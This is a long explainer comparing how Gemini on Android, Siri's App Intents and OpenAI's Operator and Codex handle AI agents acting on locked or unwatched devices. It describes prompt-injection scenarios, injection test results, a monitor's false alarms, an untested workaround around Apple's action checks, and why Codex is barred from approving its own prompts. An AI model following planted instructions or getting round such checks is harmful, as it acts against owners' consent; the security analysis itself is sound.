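The option is now in Android's public source code. By default, a virtual device has the same lock state as the phone's main screen, according to code hosted by the e Foundation, but an assistant can request a display that is always unlocked. Lee's *Always initialize FLAG_ALWAYS_UNLOCKED DCs unlocked* describes a related fix. Android normally locks any display added to a locked phone, but with the fix it leaves always-unlocked displays open.

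Even when the display is unlocked, the agent can use only the approved apps. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to the source code, explains that the session can never launch Android's permission controller, which manages what each app may do. Without this limit, an agent working at night might grant itself a new permission, much as the trojan in Cleafy's report tapped "Allow" in Android's own dialogs.

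The code shows that Android can keep an agent's display open while the phone is locked, but not that Gemini uses this option on phones people can buy. Neither Google's public guide to Computer Control nor the help page mentions the option, so an owner who locks the phone in the middle of a grocery order can't tell from Google's documentation whether the order will continue.

### The setting Google has not released

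Stronger evidence of Google's plans appeared in July 2026, when the website Nerd's Chalk found text for new settings in Companion Device Manager, the part of Android that connects a phone to other devices. Android Authority confirmed the find. One setting, called "Screen automation", would let an app operate other apps that the owner has allowed and complete tasks "even if the screen is locked".

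To switch this on, the owner would confirm their PIN to pair the trusted app with the phone, and could later turn off individual features in Android's settings. A second feature, "Proactive assistance", would read an app's screen to offer suggestions.

Android Authority thinks the owner has to enter the PIN, but the wording leaves some doubt. The text includes one message for the side that starts the pairing and another for the side that responds, as in Bluetooth pairing, so "PIN" might mean a temporary code that the owner compares on two screens. If so, a flatmate who picked up the unlocked phone might be able to approve the pairing, which they couldn't do if it required the phone's own PIN.

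Google does not appear to have released the setting to the public as of early December 2026. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that the stable version of Android 17 QPR2 came out on 10 November, but Google has not announced locked-screen automation as part of it. The July text remains unreleased code, which Google could change or abandon. It is also a weak sign that Gemini can't yet work freely on locked phones, because Google would have less reason to write a separate permission if it could.

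The effect of the setting would depend on which apps Gemini can operate. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports 114 apps on the list in stable Android 17 QPR2 and 20 more in a test version. Gemini started with six apps in March. Android checks each app's signing certificate, which identifies its developer, so a fake shopping app can't get onto the list by copying a real app's name.

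The list already includes Microsoft Outlook, though Gemini can't yet automate it. A locked session in Outlook could expose years of email and let the agent write to anyone in it, while one in a coffee app might expose the owner's usual order and address. An owner who agreed to locked automation for coffee and taxis might not agree to it for email, so Google should ask again before adding apps like Outlook.

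### What a PIN proves

If the PIN required at pairing is the phone's own, it would keep a child with a borrowed phone, or a thief who snatched the phone while it was unlocked, from giving an app lasting access. It wouldn't stop the criminals in Cleafy's report, who already had their victims' PINs.

But entering the PIN shows only that someone who knew it trusted the app that day. For example, an owner might pair Gemini in January. One night in June, while the owner is asleep, Gemini might follow an instruction planted in a shopping app and change the delivery address. The owner agreed to let Gemini work while the phone was locked, but not to change the address.

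People already agree to some things in advance. Few find it alarming that a monthly rent payment goes out without approval each time, but the tenant knows the amount, recipient and date when setting it up. The owner of a phone can't know an agent's actions when pairing the app, because the agent chooses them from what it finds on the screen. Consent in advance works better for a task with few possible outcomes, such as comparing taxi prices, than for one in which the agent can write to strangers.

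Android already requires a session to start on an unlocked phone, which narrows the gap because someone able to unlock the phone was there minutes, rather than months, before the agent acted. The owner can narrow it further by choosing "Ask every time" in Gemini's settings, which ties each approval to a particular request.

Google may find the rule hard to keep, because it would block a job the owner scheduled for 3 a.m. if the phone was locked when the session had to start. Android's framework for calling app functions already has a label for requests that a user scheduled in advance, according to aospbooks. If Google wants screen automation to handle scheduled jobs too, it will have to let sessions start on a locked phone or have the owner start them before going to bed.

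The July text doesn't specify whether a paired app could start a task on a locked phone. Google promises in its security post that Gemini automates a task only when the owner tells it to, but a spoken request could meet that condition while the phone is still locked. A guest who said "Hey Google, order a pizza" near a locked phone might then start a session. The current rule prevents this without Gemini having to recognise anyone's voice.

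Even if the phone is unlocked when the agent starts, the owner may not know what the agent does twenty minutes later. Only a check at the moment of the action, such as a fingerprint before the agent sends a message or places an order, can confirm that the owner knows.

### A stolen phone with a task in progress

Suppose Gemini's display stays unlocked behind the lock screen. At 18:00 an owner asks Gemini to order groceries, which will take nine minutes, then locks the phone and puts it in her bag. At 18:03 a thief on the bus takes the phone.

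The thief sees a lock screen, but the shop's app is still open on the virtual display and Gemini is adding items to the cart. If a notification appears with a "View progress" button, the thief can try to open the live view or take control. Google hasn't documented whether Gemini requires an unlock before allowing either.

Google's engineers have at least planned for a similar case. *Add a dialog prompting the user to unlock keyguard* (Komsiyski, 2024) describes a change to Android sample code. If an app moves from a virtual display to the main screen while the phone is locked, the phone asks the user to unlock it. The same prompt in Gemini would stop the thief from getting into the cart, but Gemini may not behave like the sample code.

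Starting a second task wouldn't work either, because Android refuses new sessions on a locked phone. The thief would be more likely to succeed by changing the first task, for example by telling Gemini to send the groceries to a different address. Google hasn't published whether Gemini accepts changes to a running task from the lock screen. Gemini should require an unlock for such changes, just as for a new task, because otherwise the thief could redirect the owner's order.

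At 18:09 the cart is full, and Gemini should stop before checkout and wait for the owner. If it does, and the final step requires an unlock, the thief gains nothing from the order. The result would be worse if the owner had asked for a task that Gemini can finish without her, such as messaging a friend the code to her front door. If the thief can read new notifications on the lock screen, the friend's reply might reveal the address.

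A thief who snatched the phone while it was unlocked would have more options. The thief could start a new session before the phone locked, and with an always-unlocked display, that session could continue after the lock came on. Android's check at the start of the session wouldn't prevent this, because the phone would still be unlocked then.

Without her phone, the owner can't press "Stop task". The October 2025 code could in principle show an agent's display on another device and accept taps from it, but Google's help page describes only controls on the phone itself. She can use Google's Find Hub on a borrowed laptop to lock the phone remotely, but the phone is already locked, and the agent's display is designed to keep working while it is locked. Unless Google makes a remote lock end the session too, she may have to erase the phone to stop a task such as a grocery order.

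## iPhone: deciding action by action what may run while locked

Each action that an iPhone app offers to Siri has its own lock rule, so a photo app could let Siri rotate a picture while the phone is locked but require an unlock to delete one. The setting that Google has written but not released would instead let an owner trust a whole app to work while the phone is locked. Apple's rules have mattered more since September 2026, when it released iOS 27 with a much more capable assistant, Siri AI, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*.

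### Functions instead of taps

Siri AI acts in other companies' apps through App Intents, functions that developers write so the system can use their apps' features. An App Intent might send a message, create an album or start a timer. App Intents resemble Android's AppFunctions. Apple introduced them in iOS 16, and they already worked with widgets and the Shortcuts app. In iOS 27, Siri can also choose among them and combine several to carry out one request.

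To let Siri call an app's function, the developer matches the function to an app schema, Apple's standard description of a common action and the inputs it needs. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (Niemeyer, 2026) demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app. Niemeyer tells Siri to message a contact named Glow in the app and ask for film recommendations. Siri finds Glow among the app's contacts, fills in the recipient and the text, and calls the app's function for sending messages, which sends the message without opening the app.

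The lock screen normally stops an agent that works by tapping, but an agent that calls functions doesn't need the screen. Apple therefore needs a separate rule for whether each function may run while the phone is locked.

Function calls also limit what can go wrong inside an app. Gemini can press any button in an app the owner has approved, whereas Siri can call only the functions the developer wrote. If the developer didn't write one for changing the delivery address, a planted instruction can't make Siri change it.

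### Three lock settings

Every App Intent has a property called `authenticationPolicy`. Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* gives its three possible values:

- `alwaysAllowed`: the action can run at any time, including when the device is locked.
- `requiresAuthentication`: the person has to authenticate before the action runs.
- `requiresLocalDeviceAuthentication`: the person has to unlock the device that runs the action.

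Apple's short definitions don't give an example of how the last two settings differ. The difference would matter if someone could authenticate on one device for an action that runs on another. Under the strictest setting, an owner at work couldn't approve an action on the phone they left at home.

A developer needs only one line of code to require an unlock. In Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk from the company's June developer conference, WWDC, the function that deletes photos in a sample app contains this line:

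`static var authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy = .requiresAuthentication`

If the developer doesn't set an authentication policy for an action, it is normally `alwaysAllowed`, according to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*. This default suits an action that starts a kitchen timer, but if the developer forgets about the lock screen, it could also let a stranger delete photos from a locked phone.

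Unlocking the phone still doesn't show that the owner wants a particular action, since Siri may have misunderstood the request. Apple uses confirmations for such cases.

### Risk ratings and confirmations

Apple designed its two main safeguards to stop different attackers. The unlock requirement is meant to stop someone who has the owner's locked phone, while confirmations are meant to stop someone who has planted instructions in a calendar invitation or social media post that the assistant will read.

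Such an attacker could change the details of an action the owner wanted, for instance by redirecting a message meant for the owner's mother. The attacker could also make the assistant do something else entirely, such as opening a malicious web page and passing it the text of an email the owner only wanted summarized.

In iOS 27, Apple attaches risk information to each schema, based on what the action can do. Deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content count as riskier. A developer who adopts the schema gets this information automatically. When Siri chooses an action, iOS combines the risk information with the current state of the system. If the resulting risk is high, iOS asks the owner to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the owner declines.

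Apple includes the current state because the type of action isn't always enough to judge the risk. Its example is a seemingly harmless action, setting a timer for brewing tea. A timer can have a label, which the model writes, so a planted instruction could make Siri put an attacker's text there. When the owner later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the label, and the attacker's text enters a new conversation. So adding something can be risky too, although Google lets Gemini add calendar events on a locked phone.

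Whether Siri asks for confirmation can also depend on whether the content is shared. In *Siri 및 Apple Intelligence를 위한 고급 앱 인텐트 기능 살펴보기*, an Apple talk on advanced App Intents features, Cancio explains that Siri might change a personal calendar event without asking but ask before changing a lunch with other guests. By default, Siri treats an app's content as private to the owner and may skip the confirmation, so developers have to mark content that the owner has shared or made public.

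Schemas also come with a default lock policy, which developers may tighten but not loosen. Suppose the default for deleting photos is `requiresAuthentication`, as Apple assumes in its talk. A developer who tries to set `alwaysAllowed` gets a build error showing the weakest policy Apple permits. This is a good rule because a careless developer can make the owner unlock the phone unnecessarily, but can't remove an unlock that Apple considers necessary.

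The defaults are hard to look up because Apple's reference pages for its photo and message schemas describe what each action does but don't list its lock policy. A developer can find an action's minimum policy by setting a weaker one and reading the error. An owner can only find out by locking the phone and trying the action.

### Actions that take longer than 30 seconds

Most of these actions finish quickly, but some need to continue after the owner has put the phone away. An iPhone normally allows an action up to 30 seconds in the background, according to Apple's *LongRunningIntent*, while a Mac sets no limit. *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework* (Mehrabi, 2026) describes a photo upload that kept failing because it couldn't finish in time. LongRunningIntent, new in iOS 27, lets such an action run longer.

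In return, the app has to report its progress regularly. Apple's sample code splits a file into 100 pieces, checks for cancellation before each piece, and updates the progress after it. If each piece took 2 seconds, the upload would need 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the usual limit would end it after 15 pieces. With LongRunningIntent the upload can finish, but iOS can withdraw the extra time and end it early if the app stops reporting progress.

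iOS turns the progress reports into a Live Activity, a small display that updates itself. It appears on the lock screen, as an Apple engineer explains in *Handling Long-Running Background Actions and Network Sync in App Intents*, and Mehrabi points out that it has a stop button. This is more than Google has documented for Gemini, but neither Apple source specifies whether the button works before an unlock.

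If the owner presses stop while the 40th piece of a photo is uploading, the sample code stops before the 41st, leaving 40 pieces on the server. The engineer recommends also adopting CancellableIntent, which gives the app the reason for the cancellation and a moment to clean up, which it could use to delete the pieces or record where to resume. Apple doesn't require this, so some apps may leave unfinished work behind when the owner stops them.

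Like Gemini's notification chip, the progress bar doesn't show the owner whether the work is correct, because it also reaches 100 percent when an upload goes to the wrong album.

Still, this kind of unattended work is easier to predict than a phone agent's task. *App Intents in iOS 27*, a developer's guide, gives the example of an owner who asks Siri to sync an app, then locks the phone and pockets it. The app runs the syncing code its developer wrote, whereas Gemini, when it shops, picks its next step based on what appears on the screen.

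Siri can also string several actions together, each with its own policy. If the phone locks after the first action and the second requires an unlock, Siri should have to wait for the owner before continuing. Android's check at the start of a Gemini session, by contrast, covers everything the agent does afterwards.

Apple gives no maximum run time for LongRunningIntent actions, and the engineer warns that Siri may have its own limit on how long it waits for a result, so an owner can't count on an all-night job finishing.

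### Three requests on a locked iPhone

Suppose an iPhone is locked on a desk, and someone asks Siri to check the weather, send a message, and then delete an album the owner shares with family.

*App schema domains*, Apple's list of the areas it has written schemas for, doesn't include weather. A weather app would therefore need a custom function, which the owner could call with a set phrase. Unless the developer changed the policy, the function would be `alwaysAllowed`, and Siri could read the forecast aloud without an unlock. A stranger would learn the forecast and perhaps which town the owner lives in. Reading a forecast does nothing that needs undoing, so it is safe to run on a locked phone whether the owner is in the room or asleep.

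Apple's schema for the message is `sendMessage`. If its policy requires authentication, an owner who picks up the phone can unlock it and send the message within seconds, but a stranger can't. If the policy is `alwaysAllowed`, a stranger may be able to text the owner's family asking for money, much as the Gemini flaw allowed on Android.

A confirmation would help an owner whose message Siri had addressed to the wrong person, but it wouldn't stop the stranger, who could say yes. A developer worried about both problems needs both safeguards.

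According to Apple's *Messages*, a messaging app that supports one of Apple's message schemas must support all of them. One schema takes back a sent message, but that doesn't help if the recipient has already read it. Another opens a draft in the app for the owner to finish by hand. If the owner is asleep, the draft waits until morning. That is better than sending a wrong message, but too late to tell a friend that tonight's dinner is off.

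Deleting the album matters most because other people could lose their photos too. Apple's *Photos* lists `deleteAlbum` separately from the actions for renaming an album or adding pictures to it. Deletion counts as destructive, so iOS is more likely to ask for confirmation.

The app should also report that the album is shared. In the sample code for Apple's *OwnershipProvidingEntity*, an album records whether the owner has shared it with family or published it, and iOS uses this when it prompts for confirmation. If the developer leaves this out, Siri treats the album as private. The risk of deletion might still trigger a confirmation, but it could fail to warn the owner that other people use the album.

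If deleting an album requires both an unlock and a confirmation, a stranger can't get past the unlock and a sleeping owner can't provide either, so the album should still be there in the morning. This is the right result for a deletion, because the owner loses nothing by waiting.

Apple's *App Intents updates* also describes UndoableIntent, which lets developers make an action reversible. An app that kept deleted albums for a month could use it to let the owner restore one. This would help an absent owner more than a stop button, because the owner would have a month to notice the deletion.

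### What the developer can get wrong

These three requests have very different consequences, so a single setting for each app would handle them badly. An owner who let a photo app act while the phone was locked would be letting it delete photos as well as rotate them. If the owner refused, even harmless actions would have to wait for an unlock. The weakness of Apple's approach is that someone has to sort every action correctly.

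In an August 2026 review, NowSecure warned that iOS doesn't automatically apply authentication policies to every intent and that a configuration mistake could expose sensitive functions. The company sells security testing for apps, so it gains when developers worry about their settings. But Apple's documentation supports the warning, because a custom function with no policy can run on a locked phone. NowSecure also credits Apple with a well-thought-out approach, and the inherited defaults do protect developers who use schemas.

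Its other concern is that an app's developer decides which actions to offer but no longer controls when Siri uses them. A developer may have written a document-sharing function assuming the owner had just opened and read the document. Siri might call that function halfway through a longer request, with a document the owner hasn't looked at in years. The developer could add a confirmation, but only if they thought of this case.

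Lock rules for actions also don't control what Siri can read. Apps can add their content to an index that Siri searches to answer questions. *iOS 27 readiness*, an article by a developer who sells iOS consulting, argues that a mistake with indexed content is worse than a mistake with one function, because it exposes everything Siri can answer from that content. A notes app might require an unlock to delete a note but still let Siri reveal what the note contains. Whether Siri could do so on a locked phone would depend on Apple's rules for the index as well as the app's.

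Some actions are hard to sort by type, since a message might say "Running late" or give out the code to the owner's front door. Apple's risk check also uses other factors, but Apple hasn't published exactly what they are, so an owner can't tell in advance whether a request will finish on its own or wait for a confirmation that nobody is there to give.

In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple whether an intent could declare its own risk level. The engineer who replied sent the question to another forum. Developers can at least add a confirmation or require an unlock themselves, as Apple explains in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

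### What Siri can't reach

Apple lists 13 areas in which Siri AI can use schemas, including mail, maps, photos and reminders. None is for groceries, restaurants or taxis, the main uses of Gemini's screen automation. Apple's safeguards are strongest for actions it has already described, and these don't include many of the errands people would most like to leave to an agent.

Developers complained about this soon after the June conference. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah asked Apple what to do with actions that match no schema. Another developer in the thread pointed to Apple's own sample app for hikers. Its trails fit none of the areas, so a hiker can't ask Siri AI to compare two routes.

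In *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer explains that a developer whose app is outside the list can still make up to ten custom functions available to Siri. These functions respond to set phrases, and the developer has to choose their lock policies without a minimum set by a schema.

In the thread that zulfishah started, a developer called quasistoic suggested a workaround but hadn't tested it. An app could contain its own agent, and Siri could send that agent instructions through the schema for messages. If this works, it could bypass Apple's sorting of actions, because an instruction to delete every trail would reach the app as an ordinary message. The app itself would have to ask the user to confirm before deleting anything.

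A custom function may be enough for a grocery order. In *App Intents vs. Lock Screen*, a developer wanted an app to place orders from the lock screen without any intervention. An Apple engineer pointed to `authenticationPolicy`. Setting it to `alwaysAllowed` for the whole order would be a mistake, because anyone who picked up the phone could spend the owner's money.

The developer could split the order into two functions. The first would add last week's groceries to the cart and could run while the phone was locked. The second would pay, and would require the owner to unlock the phone and confirm. An owner who started the first function at bedtime would find a full cart in the morning, with nothing charged yet. The strongest argument for setting lock rules by action is that the app can do the slow, reversible work alone and leave the one risky step to the owner. A single permission for the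 shopping app would have to allow both steps or neither.

Apple's own software can do more than call functions. The Passwords app in iOS 27 can change an owner's passwords by navigating websites, 9to5Mac reports. It first asks for temporary access to verification codes in Messages or Mail if any of the accounts need them, then continues without further prompts. The websites don't have to provide an App Intent, so Apple's agent can reach accounts that Siri's schemas don't cover. But it also has to read pages that other people wrote, which brings back the risk of planted instructions.

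## OpenAI's two rules: pause when unwatched, continue when locked

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, faced the same risk of planted instructions as Apple's password-changing agent. OpenAI made Operator pause on sensitive sites if its user stopped watching. In May 2026 the company took nearly the opposite approach with Codex, its coding agent, letting it keep using the apps on a Mac after the Mac locks. The owner can direct Codex from a phone.

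### How watch mode worked

Operator used its own remote browser. The user gave it a task, such as ordering groceries, and could follow its clicks on a web page or take over. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it required close supervision, which OpenAI called watch mode, according to the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks, gives the exact rule. Operator paused automatically "when the user becomes inactive or navigates away from the page", and the user could resume the task after coming back. In Gmail, for example, Operator showed a warning that the site handles sensitive data, with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

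OpenAI had tested the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. In those cases, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food.

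Three of those five mistakes happened in email, where watch mode would have required the user to be present. Watch mode probably wouldn't have covered the food order, because a delivery site is neither an email service nor a bank.

Operator's main protection against mistakes was to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email. OpenAI estimates that this cut the risk by about 90 percent. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for an average of 92 percent of the confirmations it should have. Watch mode helped with the rest because it seems to have depended on the site, not on Operator recognising a risky action. A user watching Operator in Gmail had a chance to stop an email even if Operator didn't ask first.

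Watch mode was also a backup against prompt injection. OpenAI tested the finished model on 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and 23 percent still succeeded, compared with 62 percent without safeguards. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring model caught it. Watch mode also applied in that case. OpenAI calls watch mode and confirmations "speed bumps" for attackers, a fair description, since a user who is watching can still miss an attack.

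### An open page doesn't prove attention

OpenAI does not appear to have published how Operator detected user inactivity, or how long it waited before pausing. A website can usually detect whether its tab is in front and whether someone is using the mouse or keyboard, so Operator probably relied on signals like these.

Such signals are easy to misread. A user who chats on the phone with one hand on the mouse looks present. Operator could also pause while a user is reading every step with their hands in their lap.

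A timer also lets the agent keep acting for a while after the user leaves. If Operator acted every 4 seconds and waited a minute before deciding that the user had gone, it could take 15 actions in that minute, and one of them could be sending an email. A user who closed the page before walking away would be safer, because leaving the page also triggered a pause.

Even an attentive user can misjudge what they see, as people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did. Watch mode could prevent an agent from emailing for hours while its user slept, but a user who was awake could still miss a wrong recipient.

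Operator's monitoring model could also pause a task if it detected a possible prompt injection, but it wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, a 300-step job, which Doubao's assistant can now attempt, would trigger one false alarm on average. That could stall the job all night, as could one of Gemini's needless handovers.

### Watch mode after Operator

OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025. In an addendum to its safety documents, OpenAI (2025) still listed watch mode as required on high-risk websites such as email. Two months later, it merged Operator into a new product, ChatGPT agent.

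The rule became stricter with ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. A user whose agent had read their email still had to watch when it moved on to a restaurant's website. This made sense because the agent could leak the private email there.

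OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it might revisit the rule, and that it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. The agent in Atlas, a web browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, similarly paused on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

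OpenAI has since retired all three products. It scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. The older text below still lists watch mode.

ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser that can keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* doesn't mention watch mode, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it ended the feature. Watch mode no longer seems to be in force, though it could still apply on some sites without OpenAI documenting it.

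The case for dropping the rule that the agent must pause when unwatched is reasonable. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. If an agent reliably asks before it pays or sends anything, the user has less need to watch it browse.

But an attacker may not need the agent to make a payment or send a message. An agent could leak private data by typing it into an ordinary-looking form, which might not trigger a confirmation. The same OpenAI system card reports a test of attacks that tried to make the agent fetch private data and pass it on. The agent resisted 67 percent of them when using its visual browser. These cases were deliberately hard, the score leaves out OpenAI's other protections, and newer models may do better.

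### How Codex uses a locked Mac

Codex's Computer Use feature operates ordinary Mac apps by reading the screen, clicking and typing. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT phone app so owners could direct it while away from their computers. At first, Codex could use the Mac's apps remotely only if the owner left the Mac unlocked, which was insecure, as heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* points out. Later that month, OpenAI released Locked Use to remove that requirement.

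Suppose a developer is on a train and wants Codex to find out why a button in her new app doesn't work. Her Mac is at home. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the feature, describes the sequence:

1. Before leaving home, she installs Computer Use, gives Codex permission to record the screen and control other apps, and switches on Locked Use. Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, which lets it take part in the Mac's unlocking process.
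2. She locks the Mac. On the train, she uses her phone to ask Codex to open the app and press the button.
3. When the task needs the app, Codex checks whether the attempt to unlock the Mac belongs to an active, trusted turn, meaning work it is doing in response to her request.
4. If so, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac and covers every display, so nobody in the room can see the desktop.
5. If someone uses the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again. It won't unlock it automatically until someone has unlocked it by hand.

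Other apps can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac. Outside an active turn, Codex refuses to unlock it too.

The cover also shows that Codex is working. A picture described in MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* shows "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. Under OpenAI's rules, a stranger who does so should get a locked Mac that needs a password.

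Codex unlocks the Mac behind that cover, so the Mac's safety depends on the cover staying in place and on Codex detecting every touch. OpenAI hasn't published how quickly the Mac relocks, or what happens if Codex crashes while it's unlocked. Android's always-unlocked virtual display, by contrast, lets an agent work while the phone's own screen stays locked.

OpenAI says the window for authorising an unlock is short-lived, but it gives no limit on how long the desktop can then stay unlocked. According to MacRumors, the same updates included a mode in which Codex works toward a goal for hours or days. If such a job used apps throughout, the Mac might spend much of that time unlocked behind the cover.

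### What happens when someone touches the Mac

Relocking is the best part of this design because Codex doesn't have to identify who touched the keyboard, so a flatmate and a burglar both get a locked screen.

It also lets anyone in the room cut off Codex's access to the Mac's apps without entering a password. If the developer sees from the train that Codex is changing the wrong settings, she can call her flatmate and ask them to press any key. OpenAI says this relocks the Mac but doesn't say it cancels the task, so Codex may carry on with file edits and commands that don't need the desktop.

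But a cat on the keyboard also locks the Mac, and the developer can't unlock it from the train because someone has to do that by hand. This delays a software test by a few hours, which is much better than leaving the desktop open to whoever touched the keyboard.

### What Codex may not do

Relocking protects the Mac from people in the room. To limit what Codex itself can do, OpenAI bars Computer Use from several things, whether or not the Mac is locked:

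- operating terminal apps, in which a person types commands to the computer
- operating Codex itself
- authenticating as an administrator
- approving security and privacy permission prompts

The reason for the first two is that they could let Codex bypass its own security policies. Codex normally runs commands under restrictions and may have to ask the owner for approval. If it could type the same commands into a terminal window, it might avoid those checks, and if it could operate its own window, it might press the "approve" button itself.

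The other two restrictions prevent Codex from giving itself or other software more control over the Mac. Android similarly keeps agents away from its permission controller.

Codex can still do a lot inside an approved app. If the developer approves her browser, Codex can act on any site where she is signed in. OpenAI warns that those sites may treat Codex's clicks as hers.

### Supervising from a phone

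The developer connects her phone by scanning a code on the Mac and signing in to the same ChatGPT account, with a second login step if the account requires one. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, she can then follow Codex's work through screenshots, test results, terminal output and diffs, which show the changed lines in a file. She can approve commands and other actions, answer questions, and send new instructions. Codex notifies her when it finishes or needs her attention.

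Codex also asks before using each new app, unless she has chosen "Always allow" for it. If a task uses an app she has never approved, she will probably get at least one request on her phone.

Unlike an owner who is asleep, she can still supervise while away from the Mac, but OpenAI doesn't require her to. Watch mode would have paused the agent when she put the phone away, whereas Codex can keep working until it needs an answer.

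The developer also can't see everything from her phone. Changes that Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in its list of changes until the app saves them and the project tracks the file. If Codex changes a setting in another app, she may only see it in a screenshot.

Some private information also reaches the phone. OpenAI promises in *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) that files and credentials stay on the Mac, but it lists screenshots and diffs among the updates it sends to the phone. A diff of a program contains source code, and a screenshot can show a password. Vaughan (2026) therefore goes too far in *Codex Remote GA*, a developer's setup guide, when he claims that source code and passwords for online services never leave the Mac.

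A thief who took the phone while it was unlocked might be able to start a task, and Codex might then unlock the Mac because the request came from a connected device. OpenAI does not appear to have documented a fingerprint check for each new task. As with the PIN in Google's unreleased setting for locked phones, connecting a device shows only that the owner trusted it at the time.

This works only while the Mac is awake, online and running Codex. A laptop with its lid closed also needs power and an external display. If the home internet fails, the developer stops receiving screenshots and can't send a stop command. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a task already in progress would stop too.

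### Where Locked Use is available

At launch, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland from Computer Use, and therefore from Locked Use. It extended Computer Use to those regions in June 2026, on macOS and Windows, according to *Now in Europe*, a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's changelog.

That announcement doesn't mention Locked Use. But according to a copy of OpenAI's May release note on Devicebase, Locked Use is "subject to existing Computer Use regional constraints", so lifting those constraints should have made it available on Macs in Europe too. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

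In May, heise reported that Locked Use didn't exist on Windows. By July, according to Vaughan, owners could control Codex on a Windows PC from a phone, but that doesn't mean Codex could unlock the PC.

OpenAI has since moved Computer Use into its general ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests using it to check a budget spreadsheet or start a playlist, tasks aimed at a much wider group than software developers. The guide doesn't mention Locked Use.

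### Two different dangers

Suppose an agent is answering a user's email when the user leaves for lunch. In watch mode, the agent pauses and leaves the draft unsent. With Locked Use, the Mac locks and the agent can keep working while the screen is covered. The cover prevents a passing colleague from reading the email, but the agent can still send it to the wrong person.

In watch mode, the agent paused when the user was away, mainly because it might make a mistake or follow a planted instruction. Locked Use lets the agent keep working while the user is away and protects the computer from other people. One product could do both, with an agent that keeps working on a spreadsheet while the Mac is locked but pauses when it reaches the user's online banking.

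OpenAI had some reason to be more permissive with Codex. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files, so they can undo a bad change in the morning, which they can't do with a sent email. This argument weakens as Computer Use spreads from programming to household spreadsheets and web forms.

In the guide that introduces Locked Use, OpenAI still tells users to stay present for account, security, privacy, network, payment and credential settings. It also tells them to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they are present and can approve each step. OpenAI evidently doesn't consider a covered screen and automatic relocking enough protection for such tasks.

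Operator enforced this kind of rule in software, but Codex users have to remember it themselves, and OpenAI doesn't define "present". A developer who approves every step from her phone could argue that she is present, even though she can't reach the keyboard. An owner who chose "Always allow" for the browser and went to sleep clearly isn't present, but Codex could keep working on a page where that owner is signed in.

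### What could work on a phone

OpenAI has documented Locked Use only for Macs, so how well its safeguards would work on phones is a matter of inference.

Relocking would probably work well. In the earlier example of a thief who steals a phone during a grocery order, the session could end as soon as the thief touched the screen, before they could open the live view. But people carry phones in pockets and bags, where they get touched by accident far more often than computers do. The maker would have to design the phone to ignore those touches, and perhaps to let the owner silence an alarm without ending the task.

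A phone could also check that each unlock belongs to a task the owner started and close the agent's display when that task ends. The ban on approving permission prompts would also apply on a phone. Android wouldn't need the cover because it has virtual displays.

OpenAI could not directly reuse the authorization plug-in on phones. Apple lets other companies' software take part in unlocking a Mac, but neither Android nor iOS lets an ordinary downloaded app do the same. Google, Apple or the phone's manufacturer would have to add that ability, so OpenAI couldn't bring Locked Use to the iPhone by itself.

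Remote approval is harder when the agent runs on a phone, because an owner who is away from the phone needs a second device. The developer on the train can supervise her Mac from her phone, but if she leaves a phone agent running at home, she needs a laptop, tablet or watch to approve its actions. If the phone is in her pocket, a notification that requires a fingerprint would be enough.

Watch mode might work better on a phone than it did in a browser. Some phones already use the front camera to check whether someone is looking, so that the screen doesn't dim while they read. Looking at the screen is better evidence of attention than moving a mouse, but a person can look without reading. A blind owner who follows the agent by listening could also fail the check, and would need another way to show they were there.

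If the rule to pause when unwatched applied to every app, an agent couldn't work unattended, because it would pause whenever the owner put the phone in a pocket. Phone makers could instead limit the rule to email and banking, as OpenAI did with Operator, and let the agent fill a grocery cart while nobody is looking.

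## Agents that run on a server while the phone is locked

A company that can't change a phone's lock screen can still run its agent on a server. The user can start a task from the phone, then lock the phone or switch it off while the agent keeps working. Android's rules for locked displays and Apple's lock settings for app functions then no longer determine whether the task can continue.

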